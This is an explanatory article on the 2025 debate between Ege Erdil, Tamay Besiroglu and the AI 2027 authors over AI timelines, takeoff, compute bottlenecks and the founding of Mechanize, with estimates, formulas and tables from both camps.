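# The 2025 debate between Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and the authors of AI 2027 over AI timelines and takeoff

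## The two camps and their exchange in 2025

In the spring of 2025, two small groups of forecasters published rival accounts of how, and how soon, artificial intelligence will change the world. The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo directs, released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and within about a year become superintelligent, meaning far better than any human at nearly every mental task. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who were leaving the research group Epoch AI to start a company called Mechanize, thought it would take about twenty years for AI to be able to do everything people do in jobs at a computer. They also expected the big speed-up to come mainly from AI spreading through ordinary work of every kind, and only in small part from automated research.

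The two groups disagreed about both timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and takeoff, which is the period when AI progress or economic growth speeds up sharply.

Both camps expect far more from AI than most people do. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and his frequent co-author Matthew Barnett wrote that AI will eventually outperform humans at nearly all economically valuable work, and that growth could then be ten or more times faster than today. Kokotajlo's group expects much the same end state, but far sooner and by a different route. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) called his own twenty-year timeline "quite aggressive" compared with what most people in the world think, and mentioned the economist William Nordhaus, who believes more than a century may remain.

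### The people

Kokotajlo became known for *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 blog post that told the next five years of AI as a story. He told Dwarkesh Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, an episode of Patel's podcast, that he had meant to go further. He deleted the 2027 chapter because the automation of research was taking off by that point in his draft and he found it too confusing. He later worked at OpenAI and resigned in 2024. The company told him to sign a non-disparagement agreement or lose his stock options, and he refused, with millions of dollars at stake. OpenAI dropped the demand after a public scandal.

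Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, helped write *AI 2027* and says that refusal was a large part of why he trusted Kokotajlo. Eli Lifland, another member of the team, belongs to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with an outstanding competition record. He said in a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the team tried to write down what they thought most likely on the big points, then added many details they knew were individually unlikely.

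On the other side of the debate, Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI in 2022. It studies trends in AI, such as the growth in the computing power that companies use to train their models. Erdil and Barnett were researchers there, though they disagreed substantially with each other.

Kokotajlo and Erdil had also argued about timelines in 2023. In Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil (2023), *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue with Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy, each gave a median estimate of how long it would take until AI could do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote, meaning they thought it as likely as not to happen within that time. Kokotajlo said 4 years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40.

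### What each side expects

AI improves either because companies use more computing power ("compute") or because researchers find better methods ("algorithmic progress"). Finding better methods takes clever people and chips to test their ideas on. The compute used for these tests is called experimental compute, as distinct from the compute used to answer customers' questions.

If AI systems could do the researchers' job, they could find better methods that let the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers, which would then find the next improvement faster. If this loop kept accelerating on a roughly fixed stock of chips, it would be a software-only singularity. Erdil's test for one is whether algorithmic progress runs ten times faster for at least a few months in a row while the stock of compute no more than doubles. He gave that about a 10% chance over the coming decade.

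This loop is central to the AI Futures Project's view. Alexander told Patel that the scenario concentrates on coding because coding starts the loop. AI systems first help human researchers and then replace them, and the team tracks the effect with a "progress multiplier", the number of months of ordinary algorithmic progress that one month with AI help delivers. The scenario puts it at around five in early 2027. On this view, whatever AI still cannot do at that stage matters little, because a research force running ten or a hundred times faster can solve it later. The wider economy does not need to change first, and most of the important developments happen inside one company.

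Besiroglu thinks "intelligence explosion" is a poor name for what is coming. He told Patel it is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Horsepower did rise sharply, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities all changed together, and growth came from the combination. He and Erdil expect the same of AI. They think a researcher's job is about as messy as other office jobs, so they don't expect AI to master it long before the rest. They also argue that better AI needs more chips and data, which simulated researchers in a data centre can't produce but a world economy already automated on a large scale by AI could. They therefore expect the acceleration to come late, after most people have seen AI change their own work.

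### The exchange, in order

Epoch published Erdil and Barnett's essay on broad automation in March 2025, before *AI 2027* came out. The essay argued against the view, common among heads of AI companies, that AI will matter mostly through scientific research. In a podcast released on 28 March, *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* (Erdil and Barnett 2025), the two compared their own forecasts. Erdil's median estimate for when economic growth would pass 5% a year for a couple of years running was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15 years away. Barnett remarked that he stood about as far from Erdil as from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who was talking about 2026 or 2027. "The Epoch view" is therefore a view about how takeoff works, with no agreed date.

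The AI Futures Project released *AI 2027* on 3 April, and Patel published a long interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander the same day. On 17 April he published one with Erdil and Besiroglu, and presented their view as a totally different scenario. Erdil guessed "around 2045" for an AI that could do everything a remote worker does, and Besiroglu put it about five years earlier. Erdil and Besiroglu also announced their company, Mechanize, that day.

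Erdil's essay on multi-decade timelines, published on 26 April, is the most direct answer to *AI 2027* from his side. He complained that people in AI treat forecasts of one to ten years, such as those in the scenario, as a default that others must argue against. He also said that, unlike the scenario's authors, he expects no substantial acceleration until AI has already automated much of the economy.

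The AI 2027 team's replies to the other camp are harder to identify. A few weeks after the launch, when almost a million people had visited the scenario's website, the team answered its critics in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. The post responds to many objections but does not name Erdil, Besiroglu or Barnett. Two of the objections are similar to theirs, and the answers partly apply to their arguments.

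Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, had argued that AI progress slows itself down as AI becomes important, because serving customers uses compute that could have gone to research, and investors will want to see successful products before they fund more growth. The AI Futures Project agreed that these effects are real, but replied that the intelligence explosion would take only about a year and that private demonstrations would keep investors paying for that long. This answers the concern about funding, but it is a weaker reply to Erdil, who doubts that the explosion can happen at all on the chips a company already has.

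Steve Newman, a software engineer, came closer to raising that doubt. He noted that the scenario's takeoff forecast fits roughly a century of research without AI help into about a year, and that a single step that couldn't be sped up would undermine it. The AI 2027 team endorsed a reply by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that once AI is better than the best humans at every part of research, no human-only step remains to slow it down. But he granted that a shortage of compute "could be very important", and this is the bottleneck Erdil emphasizes most.

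Other people did address Erdil and Besiroglu by name. Online commenters challenged Erdil's essay, and several objected that his model does not account for AI systems much faster and smarter than any human. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote the longest response to the podcast, much of it about the new company.

### The quarrel over Mechanize

Mechanize sells simulated environments for training AI to the leading AI labs, which do the training themselves. The environments are used for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes whatever earned a high score more likely. Mechanize builds the graders and the tasks, which simulate office work such as adding a feature to a program or finding a bug in one. The company began with software engineering and eventually wants to enable the automation of all valuable work. Its launch announcement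 estimated the potential market at about $60 trillion a year, the world's total wages. Besiroglu told the *New York Times* that he wanted a fully automated economy as fast as possible, a remark that The Algorithmic Bridge reprinted with some anger in *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job 'as Fast as Possible'*.

Many people who worry about AI took this badly, mostly because of where the founders had come from. Zvi Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize* collected the reactions. Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, praised the founders' work at Epoch and was sad to see them join what he regarded as the race to build general AI. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, found it jarring that people who had built public tests of AI ability would use that work to speed AI up. Besiroglu then told Ngo that the founders had never been part of the AI safety community.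 Ngo passed this on but mostly stood by his complaint, because he thought they had gained a good deal from that community. Tao Lin, an acquaintance, backed Besiroglu, saying that the three founders had discussed safety in good faith and had never sounded opposed to acceleration. The best evidence to the contrary was a recent statement that AI risks deserve to be taken seriously, but it came from Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, who did not found Mechanize. On the public evidence, the charge of betrayal looks weak, but the charge of doing harm does not depend on whether anyone changed sides.

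Patel's position was also awkward. He had interviewed each camp at length within two weeks, but he is an investor in Mechanize, Erdil and Besiroglu's company, and his episode with them was where some listeners met the long-timelines view. He disclosed the investment in the episode's notes, and early in the interview he repeatedly put the case for short timelines to them.

Zvi granted that the founders' choice followed from their beliefs. If superintelligence is decades away, automating everyday jobs mostly makes life better in the meantime. If it is close, as Zvi thinks, the same training data brings it closer and leaves less time to prepare. He also disputed the reasoning behind the long forecast. Erdil had said that travel agents spend little of their time booking flights, so an AI that books flights doesn't replace them. Zvi answered that an AI able to do nine tenths of a job lets one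 worker do what ten did, and that the remaining skills would probably not lag far behind. He was not reassured by the small share of work that AI had automated so far, which he compared to the small number of Covid cases in February 2020. He also found it odd that people who say AI lacks basic practical competence would found a company to supply the training for it. Mechanize's success would count against its founders' own timelines, though that doesn't settle whether Zvi's criticism is right.

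Barnett defended the company in online discussion. He thought a software singularity was unlikely, so automating programming mattered to him mainly because programmers earn a large and growing share of office wages. He added that he would favour speed even if he expected a singularity, because people alive today would get better medicine and more wealth sooner. He saw no predictable long-run harm large enough to outweigh those benefits.

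Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* makes the company's business case by arguing that a lack of realistic practice environments will soon hold back training. The founders made their broadest statement on 6 October in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), which argued that full automation is inevitable and desirable. They wrote that inventions appear once the groundwork exists, regardless of who is around to make them. For example, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, on different continents. They argued that societies can hold back a technology that has good substitutes, as the United States did with nuclear power, but have not managed to hold back one that gives a large and quick advantage, such as nuclear weapons. They attributed the apparent exception of human cloning to how slowly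 its benefits would arrive. They also argued that AI that replaces people will outcompete AI that only assists them, because an assistant still needs a human in the room, while a thousand robots that work alone can clean a thousand rooms.

Even if all of that is right, the date remains open, and the date is what Zvi was arguing about. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that barriers can delay a technology, and they say the real choice is whether to hasten this one. The case for hastening it has to rest on the essay's second half, which covers the cures and abundance that automation would bring. There the founders assert that the benefits will far exceed the downsides, but they don't discuss the possibility that people lose control of the systems doing the work.

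Google was in talks in August 2026 to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). The Chinese portal Sina relayed a Business Insider report on 12 September that the hiring deal had gone through (*谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板*, 2026). Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile listed him at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, from August.

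## Whether automated research or broad automation drives takeoff

AI 2027 argues that AI must take over AI research before takeoff can begin, while Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu argue that it must take over ordinary work of every kind.

### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, divide progress toward superintelligence into four milestones. The first is the superhuman coder. A company that has one can use 5% of its compute to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and each agent finishes coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's best coder. People still decide which experiments are worth running. The second milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, takes over that job too. The third, the superintelligent AI researcher, is twice as far ahead of the company's best human researcher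 as that person is ahead of the median one. The fourth, superintelligence, has this kind of lead over the best humans at every mental task.

For each gap between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how many years human researchers would need to cross it with no AI help and no extra chips. They then divided those years by the progress multiplier, which rises as the AI improves. Their median estimates were:

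| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone | Years with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | 0.16 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – |

The first gap would take four years of human work. At a steady multiplier of 5, that would shrink to 0.8 years, or almost ten months. But the multiplier climbs from 5 to 25 by the end of the gap. If it climbs at a constant percentage rate, it averages about 12.4, and the four years shrink to 0.32 years, a little under four months.

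The multipliers are educated guesses. Coding a hundred times faster doesn't make research a hundred times faster, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish and then discuss the results. So Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated smaller gains, such as 1.5 to 3 times from concentrating a company's chips on its most urgent project, and 1.2 to 2 times from wasting less compute on experiments with bugs. Multiplying all the gains together gave 5.8, and they settled on 5. The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which they thought was too high. They preferred two other estimates, 26 and 24, which rely on small surveys of AI researchers.

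To estimate the next multiplier, they asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much better the best researchers are than the median ones. The typical answer was that the best have 3.25 times as much research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The superintelligent researcher is two such steps above the best human, which multiplies progress by roughly 10, raising the multiplier from 25 to 250.

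The 19 years come from assuming diminishing returns, with each equal gain in ability requiring total research effort to grow by the same proportion. If it takes 10 years of human research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and 5 more to match its best, the second step increases total effort by half. An AI twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median would require total effort to grow by half two more times, from 15 years to about 34, which is 19 more.

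Kokotajlo gave Patel roughly the same multipliers from memory: 5, 25 and then hundreds or perhaps 1,000. He said the fivefold gain applies only to algorithms. About half of recent AI progress has come from using more compute, and superhuman coders wouldn't make chips arrive any faster. He therefore put overall progress at about 2.5 times its usual pace. Counting the compute half at its ordinary speed would make it 3, but either way the acceleration at the first milestone is fairly modest.

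The speed-up from automating coding may be smaller still. A defender of the scenario, commenting on a sceptical post at the AI newsletter Interconnects, expected superhuman coders to make algorithmic progress about three times as fast. He thought the larger multipliers could still hold, because they depend on AI that is better than people at research as a whole. The scenario's own team, the AI Futures Project, later lowered its estimates of the speed-up before coding is fully automated, which is a large part of why the forecasts in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved later.

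Alexander explained the scenario more simply to Patel, telling him to think of its timelines as reaching 2070 or 2100, with the last 50 to 70 years of progress all happening in 2027 and 2028. The human-only medians in the table add up to even more, 118 years. Most people would agree that AI could overcome its present weaknesses by 2100, and he was only saying that this progress might come early. The argument works if researchers could make those decades of progress on a fixed stock of chips, but not if the progress depends largely on building factories or watching how AI copes in real jobs.

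Kokotajlo and Lifland say they are very unsure. Their 80% range for the second gap runs from 2.3 to 380 human-only years, and for the third from 2.4 to a million. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, superintelligence could follow within months or not until after 2100. The median of about a year reasonably summarizes their beliefs, but little evidence supports it.

### How superintelligence would build a robot economy

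A superintelligence running on servers still needs robots or people to do physical work. Lifland told AXRP that the intelligence explosion of 2027 leads to an "industrial explosion" in 2028, in which robots build more robots.

Alexander told Patel how the team had estimated the speed of converting factories to make robots. The fastest conversion they could find was in the Second World War, when American car plants switched to bombers. It took about three years from the first decision until the factories were making a bomber an hour, with many silly mistakes along the way. Alexander guessed that superintelligent planners with government backing could do it three times faster, buying car factories and making a million robots a month after about a year. Kokotajlo didn't think they could skip trial and error, but he imagined them learning from real factories and laboratories much faster than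 people do.

Patel was sceptical and guessed that a robot economy able to carry on without humans might arrive around 2040. Kokotajlo took this to mean that a process lasting one year in the scenario would take about ten. He thought they agreed on the basic process and disagreed only about its pace.

When Patel described robot factories multiplying in a desert, like a new Shenzhen, Erdil said this looked much more plausible than a software-only singularity. But he doubted that it could stay so small, because chipmaking needs materials and parts from all over the world and AI companies learn a lot from having many users. He sees AI's spread through the economy as part of how it improves, whereas in *AI 2027* most of the improvement comes before the factories.

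### What past growth can settle

Erdil and Barnett start from the sources of past economic growth. In their essay for Epoch AI, they note that US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Research funded by private firms accounts for only about 0.2 percentage points of this in official estimates, and public research adds about as much again, according to an estimate by Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023). Together they account for about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving each worker more equipment, and much of the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

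Replacing labour in general would raise output more than replacing research labour alone. A 1% increase in American labour raises output by about 0.6%, and Erdil and Barnett reckon this elasticity is probably around five times the figure for research. Even economists who credit research with all the productivity growth that extra labour and equipment can't explain estimate its elasticity at only about 0.3. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. An AI that could do any job would therefore add the most by doing ordinary ones. The larger economy could then reinvest its output in more capital, which would raise output further.

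In their launch statement, Mechanize's founders predicted that "the lion's share of value" would come from ordinary labour tasks. Barnett later clarified in online discussion that they weren't playing down technological progress. He thinks much of that progress depends on the infrastructure, tools and ordinary labour around research, so automating formal research alone would raise output much less than automating labour broadly.

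Most of AI's value may well come from outside research, but that doesn't show what would make AI itself improve faster. A company could earn nearly all its money from customer service while a small research division, earning nothing, improved its models very quickly. Kokotajlo and Lifland made this reply to the essay in their takeoff forecast. They accepted that the essay might eventually be right about value, but thought automated research would still unlock huge new abilities in a short time.

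Ryan Greenblatt raised a related difficulty in online discussion of Erdil's views. If everyone's brain ran 50 times slower and the smartest person alive were only as clever as today's median person, technology would surely advance much more slowly. By the same reasoning, AI that is much smarter than any human and 50 times faster should speed up many fields. The growth figures come from a period when researchers' thinking speed stayed the same, so they are a poor guide to what happens when it suddenly increases 50-fold.

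Erdil expects the first AI systems able to do all remote work to be not much faster than people at most tasks, and to need at least as much computing power as the human brain. Much faster and more intelligent systems would come later, perhaps after AI had automated most of the economy. Greenblatt replied that companies can already pay extra to run AI more than ten times faster. He argued that if speed is worth a lot in AI research, they will buy it there well before they can afford to automate everyone's job.

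So the growth accounting can't show whether automated research or broad automation comes first. Whether AI can master AI research before other office work matters more, as does whether AI systems doing that research would soon run short of compute for experiments.

### Why research may be harder than it looks

Erdil and Barnett think people underestimate the range of work researchers do. They took 14 tasks that an occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that only 6, including just one of the five most important, can be done with abstract reasoning alone. Writing papers and grant applications qualified, but preparing tissue samples and operating electron microscopes didn't. They argue that by the time AI can do a researcher's whole job, it will already have taken over a large share of more routine jobs.

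This is a good reason to doubt that AI will quickly automate medicine, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it will quickly automate AI research, where experiments run on the company's own servers and nobody has to prepare tissue samples. AI research is the only kind of research AI has to master for the AI 2027 mechanism to start.

Erdil gave Patel a better argument about AI research itself. Tests of research ability use compact tasks with clear scores, such as minimizing a model's error on one dataset. A person who did well on them would probably be a good researcher, but an AI might do just as well and still lack skills that all human researchers have and nobody thinks to test, such as navigating an enormous code base on vague instructions.

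He and Besiroglu base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. Besiroglu argues that because advanced language is perhaps 100,000 years old and chess is far younger, evolution has had little time to make people good at such things, so machines overtake them quickly. Evolution has had far longer to refine the skills that people barely notice. In early 2025, for example, Anthropic's model Claude could probably have told a player how to get through a cave in Pokémon Red, but when it played the game itself, it was stuck in that cave for 48 hours.

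Besiroglu has a separate objection to talk of an "intelligence explosion". He doesn't think a shortage of good reasoning is the main constraint on growth, and even if good reasoning became abundant, growth would still have to wait for supply chains and other industries to catch up. He compares the term to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", when raw power was only one of many changes behind it.

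Kokotajlo and Lifland use Moravec's paradox to support a faster takeoff. They argue that if people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard to automate, research taste might be one of the easy ones. They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher, or very close to one.

Some of the limits Erdil described have not lasted. He said in April 2025 that he had never seen a reasoning model produce a mathematical concept of even slight interest to mathematicians. AI has since solved well-known open problems. In a 2026 debate with Dwarkesh Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt said that AI systems were finding interesting constructions and taking small steps towards new theory. Rapid progress in mathematics fits Moravec's paradox, but it also shows that creativity, at least in mathematics, was a weaker barrier than Erdil suggested.

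### First and last to go

The two camps' forecasts are closest on software engineering. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Mechanize predicted that AI would soon write the vast majority of code, but that most engineers wouldn't immediately lose their jobs. Programs called compilers already generate nearly all the machine code that computers run, and they never put programmers out of work. In 2000, a web developer had to code an endlessly scrolling page by hand. By 2025 it took a few lines, and there were more software engineers than before. The founders expected AI to have a similar effect at first, with engineers spending more time on work that is harder to automate, such as planning features and coordinating teams.

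A company could do without engineers entirely only if AI could do nearly everything a person does at a computer. The founders therefore think AI may take over much of software engineering before it takes over most other office work, but replace the engineers completely only near the end.

This is partly compatible with *AI 2027*. In the scenario, the superhuman coder only has to write the code for AI research, and people still choose the experiments at that stage. Mechanize's founders could accept such a coder and still think that the next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, was far off.

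The founders think the missing ingredient is the right kind of training data. Developers in 1980 could not have trained a model like GPT-4 even with enough chips, because there wasn't nearly enough digital text. They saw a similar shortage of realistic practice environments in 2025. Many environments lacked ordinary office tools or couldn't support more than two collaborators. Grading was also hard. A program can check whether code passes tests, but it is much harder to check whether the code will be easy to maintain, or whether an AI has understood a customer who doesn't quite know what he wants.

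Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, tried to estimate the shortage. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 learned from about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of non-stop work at five minutes each. They estimated that leading developers would need tasks worth about 10,000 years of human work to use as much compute on reinforcement learning as they used on the initial training of their models. That is roughly the effort that went into a product like Windows Server 2008.

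The essay proposed "replication training" as a way to get there. The AI gets a detailed description of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically, so a computer can mark the result. The AI would practise following long instructions and recovering from its own mistakes. But the founders doubted this would be enough to automate all labour, because someone else has already decided what the program should do.

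Mechanize sells training environments, so its founders have an interest in believing that such environments are scarce. But Patel pointed out to Greenblatt that Google's deal for the company suggests at least one big buyer agreed with them. Greenblatt replied that AI companies spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on data. He also thinks environments have improved mainly because developers have learned which ones to build and now use a lot of AI labour to build them.

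If Greenblatt is right, AI research is a better target for automation than most other jobs. An AI can practise by training small models and use their scores to measure its progress. Most office jobs don't offer such convenient practice. The company also already owns the equipment and employs the experts, and it saves a lot of money by replacing very highly paid researchers. But Greenblatt expects trouble with very large experiments, which a company can afford to run only a few times. These experiments are the part of AI research most like the messy work Erdil has in mind.

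### What AI has automated so far

By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, as both camps had expected, but it had automated less of the rest of research. Greenblatt said in the 2026 debate that AI systems could match mediocre machine-learning researchers, but that this isn't very useful because progress depends on the good ones. In AI 2027's terms, the companies were progressing toward the superhuman coder, while their systems' research taste was improving but still lagged behind their coding.

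There is less evidence on ordinary jobs. In April 2025 Patel pointed out that call-centre workers hadn't been fired yet, although benchmark results suggested AI should be good at their work. In the 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast debate, Greenblatt said that AI had improved a great deal even at work that is hard to grade, but could still be much worse than typical professionals at parts of their jobs.

Neither remark suggests the waves of disruptive automation that Erdil and Barnett expect before AI transforms science. The automation of coding inside AI companies seems to have moved faster, which favours AI 2027's account of the order of events. The comparison is rough, though, because employment can hold up while AI takes over much of the work, as programmers' employment did when compilers arrived. Coding is also both an ordinary job and a part of research, so both camps can cite its automation as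 support for their view.

Greenblatt, who takes the research-first side, doesn't expect AI to automate research long before every other job. Patel likes to ask his guests when AI will be able to replace his video editors, and Greenblatt thought this might happen around the same time as the full automation of AI research.

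## Whether limited computing power would stop the acceleration

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that even a million AIs able to do everything an AI researcher does could speed up progress for long on the chips a company already owns. They argue that once these AIs have more good ideas than the company has compute to test, adding more AIs achieves little, and further progress requires new chips.

Their evidence is mostly circumstantial. In their essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett pointed out that AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest improvement in software of the fields they compared, each around three to four times a year. Besiroglu told Patel that traditional software has improved by about 30% a year, roughly as fast as chips have. AI software improved at a similar pace until deep learning took off, and then it accelerated along with compute. He added that new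 methods tend to come from labs with a lot of chips more often than from universities. Many of these methods are also ways of using chips better. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was partly a way to do more calculations in parallel.

Patel wasn't convinced that compute had caused the progress. He said OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind with far fewer chips because it had a clearer idea of what it was doing. Erdil answered that if research needs two inputs, either can run short, and a badly run lab will waste its chips. His reply is fair, but it means nobody can test the theory just by checking which lab is ahead.

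Erdil also argued in his essay on timelines that most important software improvements seem to work only at large scale. Later research supports him. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews estimates by Hans Gundlach and co-authors that methods for the initial training of models improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales, but only 1.5-fold a year at small ones. If that pattern holds, AIs doing research with a fixed stock of chips might discover excellent methods that their company couldn't use. However, human researchers may have found methods that suit huge models because their employers were building huge models. With compute fixed, they might have looked for different methods.

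Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a small example of the problem. AI agents worked on a safety problem in which a weak model has to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But the agents' method didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

Erdil called his arguments "not very strong". He thought that if they failed, a software-only singularity would be about as likely as not, but he gave it only a 10% chance overall, which implies that he was about 80% confident that the obstacles are real. Other forecasters were also doubtful. In a pilot survey by METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI systems, eight experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of "effective compute", which counts more chips and better methods, would triple by 2029.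 Ten forecasters with strong track records gave 8%.

### How low the ceiling might be

How soon a shortage of chips would bite depends on how well research labour can stand in for compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, s, and often use this formula:

Y = [aL^r + (1 − a)C^r]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

L is research labour, human or AI, and C is compute for experiments. Y is the resulting research input, roughly how much useful research gets done in a given time. The weight a sets how much labour matters relative to compute.

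Suppose L and C are both 1 today and a is 0.5, so Y is also 1. If C stays at 1 while L grows without limit, Y has a ceiling whenever s is below 1. In that case r is negative, so L^r shrinks towards zero and Y can never exceed 0.5^(1/r). For s = 0.7, r is −3/7 and the ceiling is 2^(7/3), or about 5. For s = 0.9, r is −1/9 and the ceiling is 2^9, or 512. There is no ceiling if s is 1 or more.

| Research labour, with compute fixed | Research input at s = 0.7 | At s = 0.9 | At s = 1 |
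|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times today's | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 30 times | 3.1 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 times | 4.5 | 17 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 512 | No limit |

Erdil and Barnett took the 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, the scenario's multiplier of 25 for a superhuman AI researcher would be impossible. Even at 0.9, where the ceiling is 512, reaching 25 would take about 4,000 times as much labour, so a high ceiling helps the AI 2027 side less than it seems to.

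The ceiling applies to the pace of research. Erdil and Barnett instead discussed the total gain in efficiency before the singularity fizzles out, which they put at less than tenfold for an elasticity of 0.7. A lab limited to five times today's pace would keep improving its software, and its total gain would also depend on how quickly new ideas became harder to find. Erdil and Barnett offered the manufacturing figure only as an example and said they knew of no good estimate for AI research.

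The number of chips wouldn't stay fixed either. Patel pointed out that companies were already on course to have far more compute by 2027. In this formula, multiplying both inputs by some number multiplies the output by the same number, so the ceiling rises in proportion to compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3 times a year. At that rate, a ceiling of 5 would become about 17 after a year. That is still far below the multipliers in the hundreds and thousands that Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast while assuming no increase in training compute.

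### Getting more out of the same chips

The formula counts a better researcher as more labour. Kokotajlo, however, told Patel that AI research has four separate inputs: the researchers' taste, their number, how fast they think, and the compute they have for experiments.

Patel had observed that labs don't behave as if they were short of people. His friends at the labs told him that only 20 to 30 people work on the core team for initial training, and no lab has tried to hire every mathematics PhD from Harvard. Kokotajlo agreed that adding people soon stops helping, and said his team had assumed this. In the scenario, the AI researchers also think 20 times faster than people, and later 90 times, but by then extra speed adds little too. Further progress then depends on research taste and compute. Kokotajlo therefore accepted that compute is a bottleneck, but expected AIs with better taste to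 make up for much of it by choosing more informative experiments.

If better taste made every experiment ten times as informative, it would be like having ten times as much compute, and the ceiling at s = 0.7 would rise from 5 to 50. So the two camps need to know both s and how much taste can improve.

Steve Newman's criticism of *AI 2027* led to the most specific guess about whether limited computing power would stop the acceleration. He relied on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If 1% of the work must run at its old speed, the whole job can run at most 100 times faster. Newman estimated that the scenario's takeoff needs a speed-up of about 250 times, so only 0.4% of the work could stay at its old speed.

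In the reply that the AI Futures Project endorsed, Ryan Greenblatt compared AI research to pure mathematics. If someone made a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians and ran them at 1,000 times human speed, Greenblatt would expect mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times faster, because the copies could do every part of the work. This answers Newman well if AI becomes that good at research, but it doesn't answer Erdil, because the mathematicians in Greenblatt's comparison don't need experiments.

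Greenblatt had conceded that compute could matter, but he guessed that superhuman taste and flawless execution could make a fixed amount of compute more than 100 times as useful. He thought a typical AI company employee was probably ten times worse at using compute than the best one, so an AI ahead of the best employee by twice that gap would be 10 × 10, or 100, times better. But the typical answer in the AI 2027 team's survey about taste put the gap at 3.25, and two gaps of that size give only about 10. The ceiling of 5 would rise to 500 with Greenblatt's gap and about 50 with the survey's. Both estimates also assume that taste can keep improving well beyond the best humans in steps as large as these gaps, and nobody has seen whether it can.

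Patel suggested another way around the limit. He told Besiroglu that research needs experiments, and that better software reduces the computing power each one needs. Besiroglu agreed that running a model as capable as the original GPT-4 had become perhaps 100 times cheaper. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, relies on the same idea in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The paper estimates that software efficiency doubles about every six months, and says fixed compute would slow an explosion but might not prevent one.

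This works well if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, but badly if they have to test ideas on models nearly as large as their best one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that more efficient software helps a company's main training runs just as much as its experiments. If the company uses the savings to train a more ambitious model, it can run no more experiments at the new frontier than it could at the old one.

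In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that the field mostly advances when people make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. This could support either side of the debate, because AI is already good at the fixing, but making systems bigger requires chips.

### What researchers expect with fewer chips

Patel said that Kokotajlo had asked AI researchers how much slower their progress would be with a thirtieth of their usual compute, and that they expected to make about a third of their normal progress. Moments later, Patel restated this as losing only a third of their progress with a tenth of the compute. That answer is much more optimistic, and the first version is the one that fits the question.

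A thirtieth was a sensible fraction to ask about because the scenario's AI coders work 30 times faster than people. A researcher who thinks 30 times faster gets a thirtieth as much chip time for each day of thinking. If each day of thinking then produces a third of the usual progress, and 30 of them fit into one ordinary day, research goes ten times faster on the same chips.

That would be a large speed-up, but we can't tell from the survey whether it is close to the limit. The answer fits s = 1, which implies no limit, if labour has a weight of about 0.68. It fits s = 0.7 equally well if labour has a weight of about 0.82, and then research could never go more than about 53 times faster.

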